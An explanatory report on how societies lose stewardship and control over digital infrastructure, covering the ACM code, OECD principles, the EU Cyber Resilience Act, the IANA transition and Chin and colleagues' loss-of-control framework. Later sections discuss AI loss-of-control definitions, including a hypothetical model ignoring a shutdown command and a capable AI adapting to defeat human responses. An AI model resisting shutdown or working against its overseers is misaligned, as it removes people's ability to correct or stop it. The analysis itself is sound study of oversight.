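# Loss of human stewardship over digital technologies and the societies that depend on them

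## Digital infrastructure and what it means to be its steward

Digital infrastructure is the computers, networks, software, platforms and AI models that a society's other activities depend on. Banks, hospitals, tax offices and newspapers run on it. When part of it fails, they have to stop work or go back to paper systems, which their staff may no longer know how to use. Most people who depend on this infrastructure will never meet anyone who builds it, and they have little reason to think about who does until something breaks.

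Two kinds of decision determine how a digital system affects the people around it. Development decisions cover how engineers design, write, train, change and eventually retire the system. Deployment decisions cover where people use it, what it may do there and when someone withdraws it. A programmer who writes a script for her own laptop makes both. For infrastructure, different people usually make them, often in different countries, which is why it is hard to say who controls the internet.

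### Who decides what, layer by layer

Data centres, the bottom layer of digital infrastructure, are buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling. A few large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out capacity in their data centres by the hour or the second. People call this rented capacity the cloud. The companies make the development decisions for this layer, choosing what to build and which services to offer or discontinue. Their customers, such as hospitals and banks, make most of the deployment decisions because they choose what to run on the machines they rent.

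The companies that run digital infrastructure can still cut off their customers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), a society of computing professionals, describes two cases in the booklet that contains its Code of Ethics. In November 2008, the company that connected the web host McColo to the internet cut it off because McColo was a major source of spam and malware. Several of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers) had their master servers there, and the disconnection disrupted them. In the other case, Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, closed the account of the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Few people missed either customer, but in each case a private company decided what could stay online, and the ACM concludes that the role of computing professionals in such decisions is not settled.

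The internet is made up of separate networks owned by telephone companies, cable operators, universities and cloud firms, each of which decides what equipment to install and whom to connect. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body, develop many of the protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data. Nobody has to adopt a protocol, so its deployment depends on the separate decisions of thousands of operators. Naming is more centralised. The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that machines use, and a single authoritative file, the root zone, lists its top-level domains, such as .com and .org.

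Much of the software on all these machines is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy, change and build on it. Maintainers, some paid and some volunteers, control its development by deciding which changes go in, but they have practically no say over where it is deployed. A small encryption library can end up in phones, cash machines and hospital equipment, and its maintainers may learn of this only when a stranger reports a bug.

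Platforms are services through which people reach one another, such as app stores, marketplaces, search engines and social networks. On a platform, one company makes both kinds of decision and can change them overnight for everybody. Berjon's *Crisis Discipline* describes this from the position of someone who works in news media. From time to time, a platform gives publishers a new rule about a performance metric or about what will rise to the top of the feed. The platform may listen to a big publisher's concerns, but it then ignores them. Tens of thousands of career editors, with different habits and politics, used to decide which stories people saw first. A handful of algorithms, the same everywhere, now make much of that selection.

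The newest layer consists of AI models and agents. A model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developer chooses the data, the training and the terms of release, and other companies decide which products to build it into. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can deploy it and the developer cannot take it back. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Within any limits its operators have set, it makes small deployment decisions, such as which command to run or which site to open. Models now also write some of the code in every other layer.

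### One card payment

A customer buys bread and holds her card against the terminal. The chip in the card computes a one-time code from a secret key that her bank put there. The terminal is often a small computer with an open-source operating system. It encrypts the code, the amount and the card details, typically with an open-source library. It then looks up the address of the baker's payment processor in the domain name system and sends the message across the shop's internet connection and several other companies' networks. The processor, whose servers may be in a rented data centre, passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The card network identifies the customer's bank from the leading digits of the card number and forwards the request there. At the bank, one program checks the code and the balance while a machine-learning model scores the purchase for signs of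 fraud. The answer comes back by the same route. All this takes a second or two, and the banks transfer the money later, in batches.

Platforms and AI agents can also be part of the chain. If the customer had ordered the bread through a delivery app, the app's owner would have set the fees and decided whether the bakery appeared on her screen. If she had told an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked, the agent might have picked the bakery.

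Many people made decisions that shaped this payment, but none of them directed it as a whole. The baker picked the processor and the customer picked the bank. The bank's staff set the score above which the fraud model blocks a purchase. Engineers at the card network wrote the message format, and a few maintainers unknown to the baker or the customer wrote the encryption. The arrangement works well because each party only has to keep its side of an agreed interface. But when the terminal fails, the baker can only complain to the processor, which may be unable to repair a fault that lies three companies further along. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale and discuss it as digital sovereignty.

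### What computing people mean by a steward

In the old sense, a steward ran a household or estate that belonged to someone else. People in computing have adopted the word at least four times, for different purposes.

Principle 3.7 of the ACM's code of ethics concerns systems that "become an important part of the infrastructure of society". Under it, the leaders of organisations that develop such systems have an added responsibility to be "good stewards" of them. As part of this, leaders should set policies for fair access, including for people who may have had none. Computing professionals should keep track of how integrated the system has become in society, and where no proper standards of care exist, they have a duty to see that someone develops them. Other principles extend the same concern to a system's whole life, from research and design to retirement and disposal.

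Adoption triggers the duty. A company that wrote appointment software for a dozen dentists acquires new obligations once every hospital in the region books through it, even if it has not changed a line of code and never wanted the hospitals as customers. This seems right, but the duty can fall on people who are not equipped for it. The sanctions are also light. The ACM treats violations as inconsistent with membership and can take remedial action against members, but it cannot sanction an executive who has never joined.

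In 2019, the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy democracies, adopted AI Principles whose first half concerns the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The governments ask everyone who builds or operates AI systems to pursue good outcomes for people and the planet, and to be accountable, according to their role, for making sure those systems work properly. The Principles are a recommendation. Governments that sign up to them make a political commitment, but companies have no legal duty to follow them.

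European legislators went further and gave stewards legal duties. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. Because open-source code often has no manufacturer to hold responsible, the legislators created a new category, the open-source software steward. Article 3(14), reproduced in *Open-source software steward*, defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that aims to give sustained support to the development of particular open-source products meant for commercial use and ensures "the viability of those products". Foundations are the obvious candidates. Article 24, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, requires a steward to have a policy that fosters secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of them. Stewards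 have fewer obligations than manufacturers and are exempt from the Act's fines.

*Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), written for the Eclipse Foundation, which itself supports open-source projects, reports that nobody had formally defined the role of open-source steward before and that many questions about its responsibilities remained open. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, some provisions began to apply in September 2026 and the Act as a whole takes effect in December 2027. Someone who maintains a library alone in the evenings is not a legal person in the Act's sense, so much of the code in the bakery's terminal may have no steward in European law.

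### How the stewardship of internet names changed hands

The remaining use is the most instructive, because the transfer of stewardship was public and extensively documented. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions are three technical jobs: keeping the registries of protocol parameters, allocating blocks of numeric addresses to regional registries, and processing changes to the root zone. From 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, did these jobs under contracts with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, at no cost to the government. American officials called their role stewardship, and in March 2014 they announced that they planned to give it up.

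In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, Strickling (2016) told a Senate subcommittee how little NTIA, the agency he headed, had done. Before a change was made to the root zone, NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures, a role he called "largely clerical". NTIA had no authority over ICANN's daily operations and could neither reject its budget nor remove a member of its board. Strickling had a motive to make the role sound small, since opponents of the plan to give it up accused the government of giving away the internet. He answered that the government could not give away the internet because no single country or entity controlled it.

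NTIA would step aside only if the successor arrangement had broad support in the internet community, kept the naming system stable and the internet open, and served the customers of the IANA functions. The agency also ruled out any plan that put a government or an intergovernmental body in its place. Two years of negotiation followed, with more than 600 meetings and calls and some 33,000 messages on mailing lists. The resulting plan replaced the government contract with direct agreements between the operator of the functions and its customers. It also gave the wider ICANN community seven powers that it could enforce against the board, including the power to reject budgets and bylaw changes and to dismiss the entire board.

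NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned* (2016) records that the contract expired on 1 October 2016. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, has performed the functions since then, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). Users noticed no change, and the group that had coordinated the technical side of the plan remarked that the internet was working as smoothly as it had the day before.

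On paper, those who depended on ICANN could hold it to account more effectively after the transfer than before, because they gained powers that the US government had never had. But the 2016 documents could not establish whether a scattered community of registries, companies, engineers and civil-society groups would ever agree to dismiss a board.

### What stewardship requires

In all four cases, the steward acts for others. The ACM regards all people as stakeholders in computing, the OECD governments name people and the planet, and in 2009 ICANN committed to acting for internet users worldwide, not just those who attend its meetings. The European definition is the narrowest because it refers to the viability of products and only implies the people who rely on them.

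A steward also needs some control over the thing in question, meaning the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control is not sufficient, however, because a gang that has broken into a bank's servers controls them but would not be called their steward.

The gang lacks the third element, answerability. Someone must be able to demand an explanation from a steward and act if it is a bad one. The four uses differ most on this element. ICANN's community can remove its board, European authorities can order a steward to correct its failings, and the ACM can act against a member, but the OECD Principles offer little recourse beyond criticism. Stewardship, then, is directing something on behalf of those who depend on it, with the ability to change its course and a duty to answer to them.

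Stewardship differs from ownership, though the two are easy to confuse because owners are often the stewards. Suppose the appointment software that the hospitals adopted stops making money. Its owner may switch it off, subject to any contracts, but a steward has further duties. Under principle 3.6 of the ACM's Code, leaders should first look thoroughly for alternatives to ending support. If those prove too risky or impractical, the developer should help users move to another system, and users should be told about the risks of staying long before support ends. Here the same people are both owners and stewards, and their duties as stewards limit what they may do as owners. Stewards can also look after something they don't own, as open-source foundations do with code whose copyright remains with hundreds of contributors.

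The line between stewardship and regulation is harder to draw, especially for NTIA. Strickling insisted that the agency had never had the legal or contractual authority to regulate ICANN. Its daily work was clerical, so its stewardship is best explained by its control over the contract. NTIA had put the work out to open competition in 2012 and could give it to another contractor. This gave it some power to direct ICANN, though the power was blunt and NTIA seldom needed to use it. A regulator, by contrast, sets limits on what others do but does not choose their course. Officials who enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, can demand that an open-source foundation handle vulnerabilities better, but they do not decide what the software should do next.

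Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, is the hard case for distinguishing an operator from a steward. Until 20 October 2016 it needed NTIA's authorization for every change. Since then it has done the work under a contract with ICANN, after a 90-day trial in which the two organisations ran a parallel system to check that they could produce the file safely without the government. Verisign is technically able to make any change to the file, which is the most sensitive list on the internet, but it is only an operator because it has no authority to decide that a country's domain should be removed. ICANN is similarly an operator of the IANA functions, since it applies policies that the customers of those functions develop, and its board may not change them unilaterally.

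That distinction depends on somebody paying attention. If the customers stopped developing policy and reading the reports, the operator would go on making small decisions every day, and after some years those decisions would be the policy, even though nobody had appointed the operator to direct the system. The risk grows as software makes a larger share of the daily decisions.

### From technologies to societies

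A competent team can look after a file, a library or a booking system. *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of stewardship to something much larger, collective behaviour. This is what groups do as a result of how their members produce and share information. In the paper, more than a dozen researchers from biology, psychology, philosophy and other fields argue that we cannot assume a digitally connected society will correct its own mistakes, that it needs stewardship, and that the knowledge for this hardly exists.

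The argument starts from how human habits of listening, copying and judging evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, who solved local problems by voice and gesture. Digital technology then changed nearly every condition under which those habits had worked. Hendrix (2021), in *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'*, quotes the claim that a hundred-million-fold increase in group size is "certain to have functional consequences" for how a group decides and cooperates. The shape of the networks changed too. People who once had meaningful contact with at most a few hundred others can now find like-minded strangers on another continent, which helps lonely people but also extremists.

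Messages now travel faster and with less distortion, which can also help false information spread. In schools of fish, noise and decay in signals help to keep false alarms from spreading. Similarly, a rumour that once faded after a few retellings can now reach many people intact. People also now rely on algorithms for much of their search for information, and companies typically design these algorithms to maximise profit.

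The paper also argues that complex systems absorb disturbance up to a point and then tend to change suddenly, often irreversibly, as ecologists have seen in fisheries and lakes. On this view, the fact that a society seems to be coping is poor evidence that it will continue to cope. In the University of Washington's *Communication technology, study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline, researchers argue* (2021), Bak-Coleman said more bluntly that people had built and adopted technology that alters behaviour across the globe "without a theory of what will happen".

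The evolutionary and ecological steps show that conditions have changed a great deal and that some systems collapse under such strain. They do not show that societies are among those systems, and the paper describes the consequences as poorly understood, so they might be harmless. The paper therefore supports the claim that self-correction has to be shown rather than assumed, but it does not demonstrate that self-correction has failed.

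Companies already alter collective behaviour for financial reasons, so there is, in the paper's words, "no safe hands-off approach". Leaving the system alone means leaving it to those companies. This seems to me the strongest argument in the paper, and it holds even if every worry about tipping points turns out to be exaggerated, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

Kang Hao Cheong and Michael Jones agreed with Bak-Coleman and colleagues about the problem but disagreed with their solution. In a letter to the same journal, which Bownds (2021) reproduced in *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior*, they objected to treating problems of excessive scale with another large-scale institution. In their view, a worldwide coalition of experts advising policymakers would be like a weather bureau founded as a hurricane comes ashore. It might help future generations, but it would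 come too late for this storm. Cheong and Jones invoked the precautionary principle, under which people should act at once where there is some chance of global ruin. They wanted a reduction in scale that begins locally, with scientists raising the alarm through their own networks without waiting for permission from above.

In *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) asked what reducing scale would mean in practice and whether any society had ever done it voluntarily. They also argued that precaution counts against hastily restructuring social networks, because sudden shocks are a classic cause of cascading failure in complex systems and could bring about the collapse the restructuring was supposed to prevent. In response to the idea of a chorus of scientists, they pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers spoke about as loudly and unanimously as they ever have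 and still failed to move political leaders and public opinion.

The reply is convincing on these points. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom also wrote that academics should warn and inform, not engage in large-scale social engineering. That limit is sensible, but it means that the paper calls for stewardship without saying who should be the steward. The paper also proposes a kind of Hippocratic oath for anyone who studies or intervenes in collective behaviour, whether in universities or technology companies. Such an oath would tell people on whose behalf they should act, but it would give the public no way to remove someone who broke it.

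Stewarding a society is also difficult in a way that stewarding a software library is not, because the people who depend on a society are also its parts, and they react to being directed. Berjon, who welcomed the paper, recounts an experiment described by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Some players of a cooperation game had an enforcer who made them cooperate, and they earned more. When the enforcer left, they cooperated less than players who had never had one. Berjon suspects that a constant stream of platform rules wears down people's willingness to cooperate in the same way, though he admits he has not yet proved it. He also doubts that engineers are the right people to steward a society, because they are trained to remove complexity, which a society needs to keep.

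Public health officials faced this problem earlier. *The principle of stewardship* recounts that the World Health Organization defined stewardship in 2000 as careful and responsible management of the population's wellbeing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics later carefully distinguished it from paternalism, or interfering with people against their will for their own good. In the Council's account, a steward of public health avoids highly coercive measures that apply to everyone. The same restriction makes sense for digital societies, because a steward becomes a guardian if members lose their share in choosing the society's direction.

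### Loss of stewardship: a working definition

"Loss of stewardship" is not an established term in computing or political theory, so this report uses a working definition drawn from the uses above. A society has lost stewardship over its digital infrastructure when nobody remains who can change the course of its development and deployment, does so on behalf of the people who depend on it, and has to answer to them. To the extent that the society's own course depends on that infrastructure, through its payments, news or public administration, it has also lost stewardship over itself.

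A society can lose stewardship of a system when engineers can no longer repair or replace it, even if everyone wants them to. It can also lose stewardship when a few executives can still change the system but the people who depend on it cannot hold them to account. The first problem calls for technical capacity and the second for institutions, and a society could easily work on one while the other gets worse. Both are matters of degree and can differ between layers of infrastructure. A country may, for example, have firm control over its domain names and almost none over its social networks.

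Loss of control over an AI system is narrower than loss of stewardship. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop one particular system. This can lead to loss of stewardship, but it need not if people can isolate the system and carry on without it. Stewardship could also be lost in a country where every AI system obeyed its operator exactly, if the operators answered to nobody.

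People can delegate work without losing stewardship. The US government contracted out the IANA functions for sixteen years and could have given the contract to someone else. People can delegate to software on similar terms, as long as they can take the work back in practice and someone still has to answer for the result. An outage is not a loss of stewardship, and neither is a bad decision that its makers can reverse.

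The word "loss" implies that people once had stewardship, which is doubtful for some layers of digital infrastructure. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom wrote that no stewarded effort produced the transformation of information technology, and that companies had developed and deployed the technology largely to keep people online. If they are right, social media never had a steward. The definition still covers this case because it describes a condition rather than an event, but the remedy would be to build something new, since there is no earlier arrangement to restore.

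## What being in control requires and how control is lost

Stewardship of a digital system requires control over it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that people who write about losing control to AI rarely explain what control is. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever people do. Someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the result either, because she could not have relied on winning. A goal is any state of the world, or range of states, that someone wants. It can be as exact as keeping a server available 95 per cent of the time or as vague as staying solvent.

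Engineers define control as manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. This suits a power station, but a government or a schoolteacher can be in control without such an input to adjust. Engineering definitions also take the desired output as given, whereas Chin and colleagues wanted to include choosing it. They arrive at four conditions that anyone in control has to meet, and some control is lost whenever one fails.

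### Who sets the goal and what achieves it

The framework distinguishes entities, which set goals, from systems, which entities use to achieve them. An office manager who wants her building kept near 20°C is an entity. Her heating is a system because it works towards the temperature she chose without setting goals of its own. A company, a parliament or a scattered community of researchers can also be an entity, as long as it somehow arrives at goals. Chin and colleagues define having goals functionally, so a corporation can want profits in their sense without feeling anything. They also treat an AI agent as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, without addressing whether it is conscious.

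In the bakery's card payment, the customer's bank is an entity that wants to approve honest purchases and refuse fraudulent ones. Its system includes a fraud model, the staff who adjust the model and the card network's messages. The staff are also entities, and the bank cannot program them as it programs the model, so it has to steer them through pay, rules and incentives. This indirect steering still counts as control if it works reliably, just as a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep.

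The entity in control and the system it controls can overlap. Up to 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and most of them were part of both the country that wanted to put a man on the moon and the system it used to get him there. A society and its digital infrastructure overlap in the same way. The people who want reliable payments are also the customers, cashiers and engineers who make payments happen, so damage to the payment system can also damage the society's capacity to decide what it wants from that system.

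Chin and colleagues express control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns yes or no. It returns yes if the goal is plausible and the system would reliably achieve it, even if one attempt fails. An entity is in control of a goal when the function returns yes for at least one system available to it. It can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

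### Setting goals and changing them

Nobody sets all their goals at the start. For example, a regional newspaper's ideal might be an informed public. Its strategy is to reach most households in the region, its tactic is to build an audience on a social network, and its operational goal for today is to get a particular story into people's feeds. If the network changes its ranking, today's goal fails. The editors can continue the strategy by starting a newsletter. If they cannot bring themselves to give up the tactic, the small failure of today's goal leads to the failure of the strategy, and the paper loses its readers.

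An entity can also lose the ability to set any goals, as a patient in a coma does, or lose it in only one area, as a parliament does when it deadlocks on one bill but passes others. ICANN's community would lose it in one area if its members could never agree on whether to dismiss the board.

AI tools can disrupt goal-setting by changing what people can achieve. In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, the AI director of the chip company AMD, published a complaint about the AI model Claude after a February update. She wrote that her team had put in the same effort as before, but the model used 80 times as many requests and 64 times as many output tokens to produce worse results. Chin and colleagues relate this to the danger that AI tools lead people to overestimate what they can achieve. Laurenzo's account fits at least as well with another reading, that the team's goals were reasonable until its supplier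 changed the tool. In that case, the team needed to notice the change quickly and set new goals.

This first condition also exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose the newspaper's editors stop hoping for prominence and settle for whatever traffic the network sends them. They now achieve their goals reliably, so they seem to be back in control. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by counting it as a loss when an entity swaps a productive goal for one that threatens its higher goals. But this safeguard works only if the higher goal stays the same. If the editors gradually give up on informing the public as well, there is no loss under the framework. The problem is worse for a society than for a newspaper, since people who grow up with a system may never want what it has replaced.

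### Sensing, deciding and acting

To achieve a goal in a changing world, a system has to run a loop. It senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and senses again to find out what the action changed. A bank's fraud department, for example, collects data on purchases, uses a model and a threshold to decide whether to allow each payment, and then approves or blocks it. Complaints and confirmed thefts later show which decisions were wrong.

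Any of the steps can fail while the others work. Sensing fails when data are missing, late, too coarse or biased. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that cuts little-used routes based on data from its timetable app. The data leave out elderly passengers who don't use the app, so the company overlooks them, and collecting more data from the same app would not help.

Decisions fail through paralysis, rigidity or a poor understanding of the environment. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in 1970 that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Chin and colleagues add that the model must include the later effects of the regulator's own actions. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms that used no AI briefly crashed the stock market through a rapid feedback loop, in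 which each program's trades changed the prices that the others were reacting to.

Even with good sensing and a good decision, an action can be useless if it comes too late or in the wrong place. A bank may correctly identify a stolen card but block it an hour after the thief has emptied the account.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

A loop can also run perfectly and fail because none of the available actions fits the trouble. Ashby used the word variety for the number of different states or actions something can have. In 1956 he published the law of requisite variety, which limits what a regulator can achieve with the responses it has. In its simplest form the law is an inequality:

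**outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses**

Each term is a count of different kinds. The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes.

For example, a payment processor might face 12 kinds of fault, and its night team might have three responses: restart the software, go back to the previous version, or switch to a backup site. The letters A to L stand for the possible outcomes. A is normal service, and the rest are different kinds of delay, error and lost data.

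| Faults | Restart | Previous version | Backup site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C, D | I, J, K, L | E, F, G, H |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | I, J, K, L |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | I, J, K, L | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D |

Because of the assumption, no letter occurs twice in a column, so a letter can occur at most three times in the three columns. The team can therefore get the same outcome for at most three faults, and the 12 faults must lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. It can reach that minimum by restarting for faults 1 to 4, going back a version for faults 5 to 8 and using the backup site for the rest, which leaves only A, B, C and D. If it always restarts the software, it will produce all 12 outcomes. If customers accept only A, the team can satisfy them for three kinds of fault but not for the other nine. It would need 12 responses to get A every time.

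Engineers can get below this limit by designing systems so that one response gives the same outcome for several faults. If each response does this for up to two faults, the minimum falls to 12 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2. This is one reason to build services so that staff can replace a whole server without finding out which part broke. People can gain control over infrastructure by making its faults more alike, as well as by finding more responses.

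Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). Only effective variety counts when applying the law. If the night team may not use the backup site without permission from a manager who is asleep, it has only two responses, and the minimum number of outcomes rises to six. Similarly, human oversight is difficult partly because someone supervising software too complicated to follow may have a stop button and never press it. Time and volume also matter, since a web server that can answer any single request may collapse when a botnet sends a million at once.

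Chin and colleagues also stretch the law to cover things that nobody can count, such as a democracy's capacity to correct its mistakes. They suggest that elections held too far apart leave a society with too little variety, because opinion changes continuously and voters can respond only every few years. This is sensible, but it uses the law only as an analogy. A parliament's options can't be counted like a processor's 12 faults, so the law can't be used to calculate how many it needs, only to support the general advice that it should have more than it thinks it needs.

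### Parts that work against the whole

The parts of a large system have their own goals, which must be sufficiently aligned but need not be the same. A delivery company, for example, has no reason to care that a driver wants to learn the guitar if he practises after work. Two goals are aligned when pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned when pursuing one puts the other at risk.

Misalignment can arise between parts that each work as intended. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs together drove the price of a book about flies above 23 million dollars, which made it impossible to sell. Very simple rules can have this effect without either program malfunctioning. If one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 27 per cent more, each round of updates raises both prices by about 26 per cent, and a 50-dollar book passes 23 million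 dollars after 57 rounds.

A part can also be misaligned with the organisation above it. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch authorities used software to flag benefits applicants at high risk of fraud. According to Chin and colleagues, the software presumably selected for features related to nationality and income. It could be very good at that and still be bad at finding fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families.

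An organisation that discovers misalignment will want to control its parts more tightly, but this usually reduces the variety of ways they can respond. If a cloud company makes its engineers get every repair approved by head office, they cannot depart from company policy, but they also cannot promptly fix a fault that the policy did not foresee. Managers sometimes have to give up control over how people work to keep control over what gets done. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this the control paradox. It also applies to software, where an AI agent that has to ask permission before each step is safer but much less useful.

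### Whose control, and at what level

Control concerns somebody's goals, so the question of whether humans are in control has no single answer. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control and at what level. For example, when a baker's card terminal fails, he loses control of taking card payments. If his customer has cash, she still gets her bread and he still makes the sale, so both keep control at the level they care about more. In a town where nobody carries cash, the same fault prevents the sale, so they lose control at that level too.

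The four conditions apply at three scales. At the individual scale, one person sets the goals and runs the loop, limited by her own skill and attention. Chin and colleagues cite trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away, these people solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. Organised groups, from small firms to states, face the further difficulty that their members have their own goals.

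Humanity has no central authority, and its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying one another. It can still act as if it had a control loop. Scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. But on most questions nobody can say what humanity wants, which makes it hard to show that humanity has lost control of anything, and some critics argue that it never had control.

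The social network X is a good test of the claim that one party can be in control while another is not. A neural network ranks the posts in its "For You" feed. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users, in which Gauthier and colleagues found that switching this feed on moved people towards more conservative positions and towards following right-wing accounts. Going back to a chronological feed did not undo the shift.

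If the company's goal is to keep people on the site, it meets all four conditions. It can set and change that goal without asking anyone. It can record what users do, use the ranking model to choose what to show them next, and alter their feeds accordingly. It has as many responses as there are ways to order the posts, and it can retrain the model if the ranking stops serving the goal.

Suppose the surrounding society wants its political opinions to form through open argument. A parliament can declare this goal, so the first condition may hold. The loop is much weaker. Outside researchers had to run an experiment to detect the effect, and their results came out about three years later. Legislators have only a few slow responses, such as fines and new laws, to a ranking that differs for every user. The company's interest in attention also has no particular connection with open argument. With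 respect to their own goals, the company is in control of the platform and the society is not.

That verdict depends heavily on the goals in the example. Many users may want to be entertained, and the feed may serve them well. The experiment measured a change in attitudes, which newspapers also cause, and did not test whether people would have rejected the change on reflection. The framework is useful because under it critics of a platform must say whose goal they mean, but it offers no way to establish a society's goal when its members disagree. The experiment also does not show that the company wanted its users to become more conservative. If the company did not want this, the shift was nobody's goal, and neither the company nor the society was in control of it.

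### Losing control without a machine gaining it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because control is not a fixed quantity and several parties can lose it at once. In stories about AI takeover, by contrast, control passes from people to machines. Ashby's inequality shows two ways people can lose control, neither of which requires a machine with goals of its own. If the processor's 12 kinds of fault become 60 and the team still has three responses, the minimum number of outcomes rises from 4 to 20. If the faults stay at 12 and the company cuts the team's responses from three to two, the minimum rises from 4 to 6.

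AI has already increased the disturbances that some institutions face. The open-access archive arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, received more low-quality papers produced with AI than its moderators could handle. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would consider survey articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. Courts have a similar problem with fabricated evidence. Such material takes far less effort to produce than to check, so the people checking it fall behind even if nobody is trying to overwhelm them.

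The payments company Klarna reduced the range of customer problems it could handle well. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, 2.3 million in the first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna shrank its workforce, and the assistant's speed on common queries hid the loss of people who could deal with rare ones. The quality of service then fell, particularly in unusual cases, and the company admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again.

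Organisations that rely on the same few suppliers could all lose control at the same time. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the large language models that businesses use through programming interfaces. If one of those services fails, thousands of firms may lose control of their own work at once, without the supplier or anyone else gaining it.

These cases support the claim that AI far below superhuman ability can cause people to lose control. But the claim is easy to satisfy, because Chin and colleagues count even missing a train as a loss of control. Such losses are bound to be common and mostly trivial. The archive regained control by giving up the lesser goal of accepting survey articles freely, and Klarna regained it by recruiting. The important question is whether people can recover, and Chin and colleagues accept this when they recommend building systems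 that absorb partial failures instead of trying to prevent every one. Their evidence does not establish whether many small, sensible delegations could add up to a loss that nobody can reverse.

### Definitions that concern only the machine

Most official definitions are about AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which would have excluded cases where the remedy was clear but extremely costly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization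 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

How loss of control is defined matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. Yet in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues found no clear, common definition in the literature on AI or in other safety-critical industries. They propose grading cases by severity and persistence instead. Three hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ.

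| Has anyone lost control? | European code of practice | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model ignores a shutdown command for an hour, until engineers cut its power | Yes | No, because they regained control cheaply | The engineers have, at a low level |
| A company steers a feed exactly as it intends, against the public's wishes | No | No | The public has, but the company has not |
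| AI systems run beyond anyone's reach but disturb nothing that people want | Yes | Yes | Only people whose goal was to direct or stop them |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the safety report's definition on the grounds that it limits the term to scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk. The definition is somewhat broader than that, since it also covers a harmless program that nobody can stop, and according to a footnote in the same paper, irreversible cases will not always end in catastrophe. The word "anyone's" leaves a more serious gap, because the definition does not cover an AI system firmly controlled by a single company or dictator, whatever happens to everybody else.

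The European wording sets no minimum severity, so it covers small and recoverable failures, which is appropriate for a developer's daily duties. But it concerns only the model. A hospital could depend so heavily on a model that switching it off would endanger patients, and under the code's definition humans would still count as able to shut it down.

Chin and colleagues' definition starts from what people want to be able to do, which the other two leave out. It needs a measure of severity to distinguish a missed train from a collapsed state. Like the others, it leaves out answerability, so it covers only part of stewardship.

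It is least helpful for the safety report's most serious concern, a capable AI system working against people. The faults in the processor's table do not react to the night team, but such a system could watch how people responded and choose whatever would defeat the response. Chin and colleagues describe the extreme case as AI adding more variety to the environment than any human system can handle, and they leave situations in which the parties react to each other for further work. Against such a system, a society could not protect its payments or its news simply by adding responses, and would have to control the system itself.

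## Whether humans ever controlled technology, and whether they should

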